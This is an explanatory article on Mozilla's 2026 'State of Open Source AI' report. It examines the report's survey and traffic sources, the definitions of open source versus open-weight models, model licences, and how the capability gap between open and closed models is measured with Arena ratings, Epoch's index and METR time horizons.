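# Mozilla's "State of Open Source AI" report (2026): findings, data and disputes

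## What Mozilla published and what it is based on

*State of Open Source AI* is a recurring report by Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox web browser, on AI models that anyone can download and run. It compares these models with the ones that companies keep to themselves, covering how capable they are, what they cost, who uses them and what stops businesses from relying on them. Mozilla (2026) released the first edition on 14 July 2026 and a revised one in September. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, is the report's public face and has the byline on the July announcement.

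In that announcement, Mozilla said that open models trailed the best closed ones by 3% in performance and that costs had fallen by up to fifty times in three years. By Mozilla's figures, open models accounted for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue. About four in five developers used open models, but more developers had put closed models into a live product than open ones. Mozilla also argued that competition has moved from the model to the "agentic harness", the software around a model that controls what an AI system can see, remember and do.

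### The terms and the platforms

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model lets others download the file, so they can run it on their own machines, adapt it, and keep using it after the developer has moved on. The developer of a closed model keeps the file, and others can use the model only through the company's product or programming interface, as with ChatGPT and Claude. In the September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), "open" means downloadable weights unless Mozilla notes otherwise. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, requires considerably more than downloadable weights.

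Many developers use open models without downloading them. A hosting company runs the model and charges for each call, much as OpenAI does for its closed models. Billing is usually by the token, a small piece of text that is often a word or part of a word. Each call, or request, may use a handful of tokens or hundreds of thousands, so a model can rank first by requests but much lower by tokens.

Mozilla's usage figures come from OpenRouter, which eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) describes as a marketplace where developers route their work across competing models. OpenRouter publishes rankings of models by traffic. On 19 August, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it.

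Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a public website where visitors put a question to two models, see both answers without the models' names, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If one model is rated *d* points above another, voters should prefer it in 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the matchups between them, or about 64% for a 100-point lead. The predictions depend only on the difference between two ratings, so adding a thousand points to every model's rating would not change them.

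SlashData is a research company that surveys software developers. It fielded the survey for Mozilla.

### Which headline rests on what

The survey is the part of the evidence that Mozilla commissioned. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, writes that SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers in May 2026. Mozilla's announcement gives the sample as "950+", and the September edition gives 1,410 or 1,411 for the questions about difficulties and reasons for giving up. The "950+" figure probably comes from the same survey, since the September chart of production rates covers only the 954 professional developers. All the claims about what developers do come from this survey: how many use open models, how many have them in production, and the 89% adoption rate in China and East Asia.

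The claim about a third of AI use is based on traffic data from OpenRouter. The announcement called this "real-world AI usage", but Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026) describes it more exactly as about a third of all tokens routed on OpenRouter. The data exclude developers who run a downloaded model on their own hardware, because their requests never pass through a marketplace. The usage figures therefore cover only people renting open models, which is an awkward gap for a report whose slogan is about owning instead of renting.

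Most of the rest is other people's work, probably including the most repeated number, the capability gap between open and closed models. Shrivastava (2026), in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, presented the gap as Mozilla's own estimate, an average across leading benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Open Source For You's *Mozilla Challenges Monopolies With Inaugural State of Open Source AI Report* gives it as 3% to 3.3%. A month earlier, on 18 June, *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) had quoted 3.3% from the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly review of the field, as the lead of the top closed model over the top open one in March 2026. Stanford compared two models, while accounts of Mozilla's report describe an average, so the match could be a coincidence, but Mozilla more likely took the number from Stanford.

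Mozilla announced that the gap "has narrowed to just 3%". That may be true over a longer period, but in Stanford's data the gap had grown over the latest year and a half, from 0.5% in August 2024. Civic Tech Field Guide also noted that Mozilla's 3.3% was up from zero "a little while ago".

The cost figure also comes from outside sources, and it is the top end of a range. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeated it from the first edition as a fall of between six and fifty times. Mozilla credits the September version of the price chart to the venture-capital firm a16z, the research group Epoch AI, the testing company Artificial Analysis and vendors' own price pages. The 4% share of revenue presumably comes from outside sources as well, since neither a developer survey nor a count of tokens could produce it by itself. Civic Tech Field Guide lists the Linux Foundation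 and public filings among the first edition's sources. The announcement names no source for some other numbers, including the 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads and the 93% of AI agents' requests that users approve by default.

Mozilla also analysed outside data itself. It checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none includes the information about training data that the definition requires. It also fitted a curve to measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to estimate how many months open models lag behind closed ones. Mozilla calls the result a "simplified reproduction".

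In September Mozilla divided the kinds of work that models do into those where open models lead, those in dispute and those where closed models stay ahead. These results need more caution than the others because the scores behind them are, according to Mozilla's source line, "mostly vendor-run". The first source listed is Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K3, the model that represents the open side throughout. A company has an incentive to report the tests on which its product does well. The blind votes from LMArena and the scores from Artificial Analysis are better evidence, since neither organisation makes the models it compares.

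### The editions

Mozilla published version 1.0 of the report on 14 July, with usage data that ran into June. Version 1.1 came out on 15 September with data to 1 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

At least one other version seems to have appeared between the first edition and version 1.1. NeuronFeed, which publishes machine-written news summaries, described a version with traffic data for July and a four-point gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a single score that combines several tests. Kimi K3 scored 57 and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 61. The first edition cannot have included these scores, because Moonshot released K3's weights only on 27 July. In the September edition, the gap is three points. Krikorian's introduction to version 1.1 also seems to retain wording from an earlier draft.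 It mentions events "in the six weeks since our first draft", and six weeks from 14 July is 25 August, three weeks before version 1.1 came out.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | First edition | September edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far open models trail | Outside benchmarks | 3%, or 3.3% | Three points on the Artificial Analysis index; five on Epoch AI's; about 4.4 months by Mozilla's fit to METR's data |
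| Fall in the price of running a model | Outside price data | Up to 50 times in three years | About 60 times in 45 months |
| Use of open models | OpenRouter traffic | About a third of tokens | Eight of the ten models with the most tokens in August |
| Open models in production | SlashData survey | 51%, against 63% for closed | The same 12-point difference |

The biggest change is in the first row. The first edition relied on Chatbot Arena ratings and the percentage gap. By September Mozilla had moved to the Artificial Analysis index, a similar composite score by Epoch AI, and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Arena votes still appear, but for narrower comparisons such as coding web pages.

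A reader comparing the two editions could easily mistake "3%" and "three points" for the same finding, but they are different quantities. On the interim scores, a four-point gap was between 6% and 7% of the leader's score. The new measures are still an improvement, because there are several independent ones instead of a single percentage, and a buyer can act on a lag given in months.

In the second row, the larger number describes the slower fall in prices. A fiftyfold drop over three years means prices fell each year to a bit more than a quarter of their previous level, while a sixtyfold drop over 45 months means they fell to about a third. The two usage figures cannot be compared because one is a share of tokens and the other is a count of models. Chinese companies built seven of those eight models.

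Mozilla's September edition reuses the answers from a survey SlashData ran in May, before K3, now the leading open model in the report, was available as a product. The answers are therefore too old to show whether better models alone would be enough to get open AI into production.

### Mozilla's stake in the findings

Mozilla openly takes a side in the debate over open source AI. TIME reported on launch day that Krikorian described the report as partly advocacy, as Tom's Hardware later relayed. Mozilla had already set out its AI strategy in *Owners, not renters* (2026), published on 8 January 2026, six months before the report's first edition. The July announcement closes with a section headed "Be owners, not renters", and in October O'Reilly's *Owners, Not Renters* (2026) still linked the phrase to Krikorian. In *Mozilla President* (2026), a June commentary for *Fortune*, Mozilla's president,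 Mark Surman, presented open source as a "rebel alliance" that could break Big Tech's hold on AI. Two weeks after the launch, Krikorian's *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) made the policy case against Washington's habit of treating AI as something to control.

Mozilla also has commercial interests. It describes a "double bottom line" of advancing its mission and shaping markets, and is investing in new AI technology and companies. Krikorian sits on the board of one of them, Mozilla.ai. Mozilla's home page lists products including 0DIN, which finds security flaws in generative AI, and Tabstack, an interface developers use to automate tasks on the web. The Mozilla Data Collective works on the supply of data. These are mostly tools used around a model, and the report's central conclusion is that open models lack tooling, support and a trustworthy harness. Because that conclusion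 is the one that suits Mozilla best, it deserves more scrutiny than the survey's plain counts. It may well be right, and SlashData's Álvaro Ruiz Cubero reads the survey the same way, though SlashData was working for Mozilla.

The influence shows more in the headings than in the numbers beneath them. In September Mozilla titled its opening section "Open models caught up on capability and price", but an early chart in the section shows closed models in the first four places and open ones in the next four. Krikorian writes in the introduction that "a case that hides its weak points is an advertisement", and Mozilla does include results that weaken its case. It reports that Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 beats K3 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work. It also reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 89% at finding several scattered facts in a million-token text, while the open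 DeepSeek V4-Pro scores 41%.

A smaller dispute concerns whether AI wrote that introduction. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, is said to have flagged the report's foreword as AI-generated. The claim has no traceable origin, and without a score, a named tester or an answer from Mozilla, it is only a rumour. Even a well-documented flag would prove little, because a detector bases its estimate on how closely the wording matches patterns typical of machine prose. It cannot show who had the ideas, or reliably distinguish a text that a model drafted from one it polished. The tester would also have to name the edition, because the September introduction covers events after July. A flag on the foreword would have no bearing on SlashData's answers or OpenRouter's token counts. Disclosure settles the question better than detection. For example, Tim O'Reilly labelled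 the October write-up of his conversation with Krikorian as created by Claude and lightly edited by him.

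## What counts as an open model

Nearly every figure in Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI* describes open-weight models, a larger and looser category than open-source models. "Open source" has been a term for software since 1998, and it implies more than a downloadable file. How much the difference matters depends on what else a developer publishes and what a user wants to do with the model.

### What a developer can release

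Besides the weights, a user needs inference code, the program that loads them and turns a prompt into an answer. With both, a company can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on the company's own examples. Inference code is rarely hard to get. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, for example, has a few lines for running the model with free programs. The hardware is harder to get, since K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to software developer Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

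Training code consists of the programs and settings the developer used to filter the data and train the model. Anyone with this code and a great deal of computing power can change how the model is made instead of adjusting the finished model.

Training data help to explain why a model behaves as it does. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed what the model memorised and forgot, which they could not have done with the weights alone. When a developer cannot share the data, a detailed description is still useful. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* suggests that a hospital could use one to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

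The licence sets out what users may do with these files. Weights released alone under a permissive licence can be more useful to a business than a fuller release that forbids commercial use.

### Which definition asks for the data recipe

In the September edition, Mozilla wrote that none of its sixteen notable open releases "ships the data recipe the OSI definition asks for". The claim is correct, but Mozilla printed the wrong definition beside it, under the heading "The OSI definition, ten points". Those ten points are the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) uses for software. They cover matters such as free redistribution, source code and discrimination against fields of endeavour, and none mentions training data. The data requirement comes from the Open Source AI Definition, a separate document that OSI released in October 2024.

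The newer text grew out of the older one. Point two of the software definition requires source code in the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. Nobody had a clear answer to what that form would be for an AI system, so OSI set out to find one with volunteers. Under the resulting definition from the Open Source Initiative, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make that possible, the developer has to release:

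- the parameters, on terms that OSI approves;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This means describing all the data, including any that the developer cannot share, and explaining how the developer obtained, selected and labelled them. It also means listing the public data and the data available from third parties, with where to get them.

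The same conditions apply to anything a developer calls "open source weights", so weights alone do not qualify, even under the most permissive licence.

The definition therefore requires developers to explain how a model was built, but not necessarily to release its training data. OSI's FAQ is a little stricter, since it includes "all legally shareable data" in what a developer must provide. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by RedMonk, a research firm that follows software developers, describes the purists' objection that nobody can independently replicate a model if its developer may leave out any of the data. OSI replies that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, and would shut out fields such as medicine.

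Mozilla sided with OSI on its definition of open source AI. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* named Mozilla among the definition's supporters in 2024, and Mozilla said the definition "avoids disqualifying a significant amount of otherwise open source AI development".

### The sixteen releases

Two years later, all sixteen releases in Mozilla's check still failed a standard that accepts a thorough description in place of data that cannot legally be shared. A developer could have passed without publishing any copyrighted books, so restrictions on sharing data cannot fully explain the result. A complete list of sources might invite lawsuits, and it would also tell competitors how to build a similar model.

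RedMonk got much the same result with a larger sample and a different measure of openness. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers published a scale with four tiers of openness (G7, 2026). RedMonk applied it to 68 models, setting aside 28 as closed and sorting the other 40 into the tiers.

| G7 tier | What the developer releases | Licence | Models in RedMonk's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code to run them | Restricts use, for example by type of business or country | 20 |
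| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code to run them | Open source | 20 |
| Open Source AI | Training code as well, and training data unless sharing is legally or technically impossible | Open source | 0 |
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Training code and all the training data | Open source | 0 |

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) helped draft the scale. The third tier broadly follows OSI's own definition but accepts fewer reasons for withholding data, as OSI (2026) acknowledged. Some developers came close to qualifying. RedMonk noted that IBM publishes detailed documentation of its training but not the code, while DeepSeek released code for one stage of training but not the full pipeline.

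Both counts of zero depend on which models are included. RedMonk left out Olmo and Pythia, a model from the research group EleutherAI, because they are not competitive with the models it tracks. Olmo, Pythia and Google's T5 had all passed when OSI's volunteers tried out the definition in 2024. Mozilla's sixteen are "notable" releases, and presumably don't include the Swiss public model that Krikorian praises in the introduction for being released in full. The finding holds for the models most people use, but not for open releases in general.

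### What the title refers to

If Mozilla had applied OSI's definition strictly, its report would have covered only Olmo, the Swiss model and a few others, and would have had very little usage to chart. Mozilla defines open models more loosely, under a heading that distinguishes them from open source. It is less careful about this distinction in the title and the July announcement. The announcement begins "Open source AI has crossed a threshold" and refers to "open models" in the next sentence.

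Krikorian's introduction gives a better idea of what Mozilla means. Its first example is a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Such a licence might well fail the ten-point list, which does not let a licensor choose who may use the material. Krikorian writes that the broadcaster owns what it built, "and that is the whole idea". On this reading, the title refers to AI that no supplier can take away, which is a coherent subject but not what OSI means by open source.

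The loose wording may also have affected the developer survey. Mozilla's chart splits respondents into "OS only", "CS only" and both, which presumably stand for open source and closed source. If SlashData's questions used those terms, each of the 79% who said they use open models applied their own definition.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 through its own products and programming interface, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, an issue of the AI newsletter The Batch, ranked it first among open models while listing the weights as "coming soon" and the licence as undisclosed. Moonshot kept its promise, but for those eleven days nobody outside the company could download K3. It was in practice a closed model, yet any ranking from that period counted it as open. Mozilla's September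 chart handles this better, with a separate label for "Weights promised, not shipped". Such a label is also useful for models like Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which came out three days after K3 with a similar promise.

The licence allows anyone to use, modify and sell copies of K3 free of charge, but adds conditions for large companies. The main one concerns "Model as a Service", which means giving customers direct access to a model to run or fine-tune. If a company or any of its affiliates does this, and the group's total revenue from all sources exceeds $20 million over any twelve months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. Interconnected, a technology blog, called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already over it. Another clause requires products with more than 100 million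 monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

These terms don't affect most users. Internal use is exempt regardless of company size, as is use through Moonshot or its certified partners. A marketplace such as OpenRouter, which only relays requests to other hosts, does not count as a Model as a Service business. The clause applies to hosts that would otherwise compete with Moonshot to run K3. Even so, Willison found seven providers on OpenRouter on the day of the release, most charging the same as Moonshot. The matching prices may reflect fees owed to Moonshot, or just the cost of running such a large model.

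K3 appears to fail even the software definition, which forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, because its licence singles out one line of business. It belongs in the lowest tier of the G7's scale, "Weights Available". Willison gave Moonshot credit for consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source". Mozilla's report on open source AI uses K3 to represent the open side, which implies that the model is more open than Moonshot claims.

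### The Swiss public model

Apertus comes from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They first released it in September 2025, and CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It uses Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence that permits commercial use. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the entire development process is openly accessible, including the training data and recipes. OSI does not certify individual models, but Apertus seems to meet its definition comfortably.

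The Apertus technical report, quoted in Falk's *What would it take for AI to be open?*, lists "reproducibility scripts for training data" among the materials released. Such scripts let others reassemble a dataset from its sources, which is slightly different from releasing the dataset itself, and OSI warns that public data can degrade as links disappear. Whether Apertus reaches the G7's top tier or the one below depends on whether the scripts count as releasing the data.

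Several of the uses that CSCS describes would have been possible with weights alone. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without relying on a commercial provider, and Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs the model locally to prepare its newsletter. The data and code matter more for MeditronFO, a framework for building medical models, because it could hardly be fully open if its underlying model were not. They also matter to Bajour's editor, Samuel Hufschmid, who values knowing what the newsroom is building on. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

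### A model with an unconfirmed licence

Mozilla's chart of the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter has a third category besides open and closed, "Licence unconfirmed". A stealth model, which a company puts on a marketplace without identifying itself, would typically fall into this category. Anyone who counts such a model as open is guessing that the company will later release it openly.

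A missing licence is a problem even when a model's files are available. OSI takes no position on whether copyright applies to model parameters. Users may need no permission if it doesn't, but if it does, someone who downloads a model without a licence has no clear right to use it. That uncertainty will probably matter to a company's lawyers, though someone experimenting at home may not care. OSI avoids the copyright question in its definition by requiring developers to state explicitly that the parameters are free for everyone. Every tier of the G7's scale assumes a licence, so a model without one fits none of them.

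### Loose and strict usage

The practical argument for calling all these models open is that their weights give businesses much of what they want. OSI itself agrees that weights let a company run a model locally, keep control of its data and avoid being tied to one supplier. RedMonk adds that a definition of open source AI may not matter much if no major competitive model can meet it.

Mark Surman made a more theoretical case on 20 August in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*. The post presents a framework from *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, a paper he wrote with Camille François, Yann LeCun and others for the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*. The work began at a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers and policy specialists held by Mozilla and Columbia University. *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence* argues that definitions of open source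 software "do not easily translate to AI systems". Its framework treats openness as a gradient and looks separately at data, code, weights and documentation. It deliberately does not say how open a system ought to be. It also holds that a model's safety depends on the safeguards and moderation around it as well as on the weights. The summary of *Openness as Antidote* (2026), from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, makes the same point.

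None of this does much to justify Mozilla's title. Surman complains that the policy debate treats open source AI as a single thing, when the details of what a developer shares determine whether openness brings any benefit. That is a reason to write "open-weight" when that is what one means. The G7's ministers likewise ask anyone who calls an AI model open to specify which components are available. Mozilla does this in its chart of the sixteen releases but not in the report's title.

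The Open Source Initiative (OSI) objects to loose use of the term "open source" because it hides what users are missing. Without the data and code, users cannot fully check why a model gives a certain answer, and they inherit choices they cannot see. OSI says about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, so a few developers' choices spread widely. It also warns that an OSI-approved licence does not make a model open source AI. Half of the ten most-used models in the first edition of Mozilla's report had such a licence.

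The strict side has the better argument about the word, mostly because Mozilla could have used the more precise "open-weight" in the title without changing any figure in the report. A legislator who reads that open source AI has nearly caught up may assume that outsiders can fully audit the leading open models, when they can do so only in part.

OSI's definition may change. RedMonk judged its adoption "minimal" after two years, and in November the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced a series of meetings on the definition's future. A revision could change how the sixteen releases score, even if their developers publish nothing more.

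## How far open models trail closed ones

On most general measures, the best open-weight models of 2026 have been about three to five months behind the best closed ones. Mozilla's first edition put the gap at 3.3%, but that percentage depends on the rating scale's arbitrary starting point. The September edition uses better measures, but it estimates the lag in months from very few tests of open models.

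### Where the 3.3% comes from

The first edition tracked the gap over a little more than two years. According to Shrivastava, closed models led by 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 and by 0.5 points that August. By February 2025, the release of DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason through problems, had brought the lead close to zero. The lead then widened to 3.3 points as closed reasoning models pulled ahead.

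This series makes it almost certain that Mozilla took the figure from Stanford. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has the same values for August 2024 and March 2026, and both values come from a single leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, rather than an average of several benchmarks. The 8.04% probably comes from an earlier edition of the index.

In March 2026 the top closed model on the Arena was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, rated 1,503. The top open model was GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rated 1,454. Stanford HAI gives the 49-point gap as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. Both are correct, because 49 is 3.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's rating and 3.4% of GLM-5's.

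The near-tie of February 2025 comes from a different comparison in the same chapter, between American and Chinese models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1,400 points and OpenAI's o1 scored 1,405. Since R1 is open and o1 is closed, Mozilla could fairly use the pair in its own series.

Stanford HAI says the gap "reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before". Shrivastava's account suggests that Mozilla's full report also made the widening clear, but the July announcement mentioned only narrowing.

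### What 49 points means in votes

In the Elo formula, a 49-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−49/400)), so voters should prefer Opus 4.6 to GLM-5 about 57% of the time.

The percentage lead isn't meaningful because it depends on an arbitrary starting score. Tunguz (2026) explains that each model starts at 1,000 points and gains more from beating a strong opponent than a weak one. If models started at zero instead, Opus 4.6 would have 503 points and GLM-5 would have 454, a lead of about 10%. If they started at 2,000, the lead would be 2%. The votes and the expected 57% would be the same in both cases. Temperatures have the same problem, since 20°C is numerically twice 10°C, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

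The same lead in points also becomes a smaller percentage as ratings rise, though the expected share of votes stays the same. A 49-point lead would have been 3.7% of OpenAI's leading Arena score of 1,322 in 2023. By 2026 it was 3.3%.

Converting Stanford HAI's points into expected votes gives a clearer history.

| Date | Best open model | Closed lead in points | Lead as a percentage | Expected votes for the closed model |
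|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| March 2026 | GLM-5 | 49 | 3.3% or 3.4% | 57% |

Open models went from losing almost three in four comparisons to winning about half, and then slipped back somewhat. Closed models' 57% share is a modest lead, but it is large for a leaderboard where the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were all within 22 points of one another. The best Chinese model at the time, Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, was also closed and scored ten leaderboard points above GLM-5.

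Arena visitors choose which reply they prefer, mostly in open-ended chat, and replies are not marked right or wrong. Shrivastava's term "percentage points" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the closed model answered 3.3 more questions correctly in every hundred. Tunguz cautions that the score does not reflect reasoning, coding or agent work.

Researchers have also questioned how well the Arena measures even that. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argued that companies can test or swap variants of a model outside the public record. They also found that training on more Arena-style data improves results on Arena-based tests, so a high rating may partly reflect such training. These problems could inflate the ratings of open or closed models. One of the best-known complaints concerned an open model, Meta's Llama 4, although Meta disputed it.

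A near-tie in chat also didn't make open models equally useful for work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they considered Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. By this more practical standard, open models' breakthrough came in the summer of 2026, even though the Arena's ratings had placed them closer to the frontier in February 2025 than a year later.

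### Points on broader indexes

In September Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and five behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both indexes combine many tests, so neither depends on which chat responses people prefer. They use different scales, so the five-point gap may be smaller or larger than the three-point gap.

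The three-point gap applies to K3, which few users can run themselves, though they can rent it from a hosting company. In Mozilla's chart of the best score at each hardware level, the best open model that fits on a single server was ten points below the top, and the best one for a single graphics processor was 23 points below.

Artificial Analysis scored two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol, as deployed systems with fallbacks, meaning that another model can take over when the main one does not answer. This is a fair test of what customers buy, but a less direct comparison of the models' weights.

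Epoch AI built its index to get around a weakness of single tests, which can't distinguish between models that all score near the bottom or near the top. For example, a bad model and an extremely bad one can both score 0% on a hard test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks with a statistical model. Results from models that took both an older and a newer test show how much harder the newer one is, which puts all the models on one scale even if no single test covers them all.

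GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on this scale. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed by an average of 8 points and four months. The gap on 1 September was therefore smaller than usual for the year. This was to be expected a few weeks after K3's release, and Mozilla notes that the gap "resets every release cycle".

In Epoch's figures, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind closed models. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

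These scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's confidence range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the one for GPT-5.5 from 155.4 to 165.8, so the ranges overlap even though the models' scores are more than six points apart. The overlap probably overstates the doubt about which model is better, because some of the uncertainty comes from the tests and affects both scores alike. Still, the difference between a five-point gap and an eight-point one is too small to make much of.

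Points also don't convert into months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI compares its average gap of 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months. Yet the average lag is only four months, probably because the frontier rose faster during 2026 than in late 2025.

### The lag in months

Mozilla derived its own estimate of 4.4 months from METR's time horizons. METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it paid skilled people to do most of them and timed their work. For each AI model, METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of completing a task to the time a person needs for it, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

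From the lag Mozilla derived a second number, 1.74, for how much longer the closed models' tasks are. The calculation takes three steps:

1. In Mozilla's fit, the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Over *m* months it therefore grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/5.5).
2. An open model that is 4.4 months behind has the horizon that closed models had 4.4 months ago.
3. The ratio between the two is 2^(4.4/5.5) = 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

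Mozilla's example of a closed model is Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours. Dividing that by 1.74 gives a horizon of just under seven hours for open models.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reported a shorter doubling time of about 3.6 months. If open models are still 4.4 months behind, the ratio rises from 1.74 to 2^(4.4/3.6), or about 2.33, because the same lag produces a larger gap when the frontier moves faster. The lag would have had to shrink to 2.9 months for the ratio to stay at 1.74.

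The new pace for closed models, a doubling every 3.6 months, also undercuts a more hopeful result in the September edition. There, Mozilla put the doubling time at 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, so the lag would not stay steady at 4.4 months. Mozilla wisely did not draw this conclusion. If open models kept doubling every 3.9 months, closed models at their new pace would slowly pull further ahead.

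The rate for open models was already uncertain because it rested on few models. The only open models in METR's log of updates up to May 2026 are DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, some of Alibaba's Qwen models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, and METR added the last of these in November 2025. Unless METR measured others over the summer, Mozilla estimated the lag of September 2026 by extending a line through models that were at least ten months old. The best reason to take the estimate seriously is that it agrees with Epoch AI's figure of four months.

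*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects METR's results. METR averages the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact, although some people failed and some tasks had no successful attempt. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling times by less than 10%. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. The ratio between open and closed models' horizons is more reliable, because an error in the human times would tend to shift both together.

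In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans is an equal step in difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks barely get harder for AI as they get longer, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range the usual assumption works fairly well, including at the lengths where Mozilla applies its ratio. But if the earliest open models used to fit the doubling times had horizons of less than half an hour, part of their fast growth came from the range where longer tasks are barely harder.

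Mozilla misread what a time horizon is when it summed up its chart with a rule for buyers: "Under eight hours either model does the job; past twelve, neither does." A model with a 12-hour horizon fails about half of 12-hour tasks, and its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, both below and above that point. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A business that needs reliable results would have to keep tasks well below eight hours, while one that can check the output and try again might go well above twelve.

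The second half of the rule was already doubtful when Mozilla published it. In May METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November METR had new, harder tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Closed models now complete many tasks longer than twelve hours. If open models are 4.4 months behind at the faster pace, their horizon would be around 11.6 hours, so they are probably close to twelve hours too.

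All these hours are the time a skilled newcomer would need. METR's contractors knew nothing about the project beforehand, and an employee who works with the code every day would be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and a result a computer can check.

### The gap by task

The lag averages four months but varies widely between kinds of work. In the first edition, as both Shrivastava and Carey reported, open models matched or nearly matched closed ones on coding, instruction-following and general knowledge. Closed models led on reasoning, complex agent tasks and finding facts in long texts.

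By September Mozilla had moved some agent work from the category where closed models lead to "contested". The biggest change was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Closed models led by 83.4 to 67.9 in July and by 88.8 to 88.3 in September. The comparison now uses a very strong new open model from Moonshot, and open models in general didn't improve that much.

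| Kind of work | Test | Closed model | Open model | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
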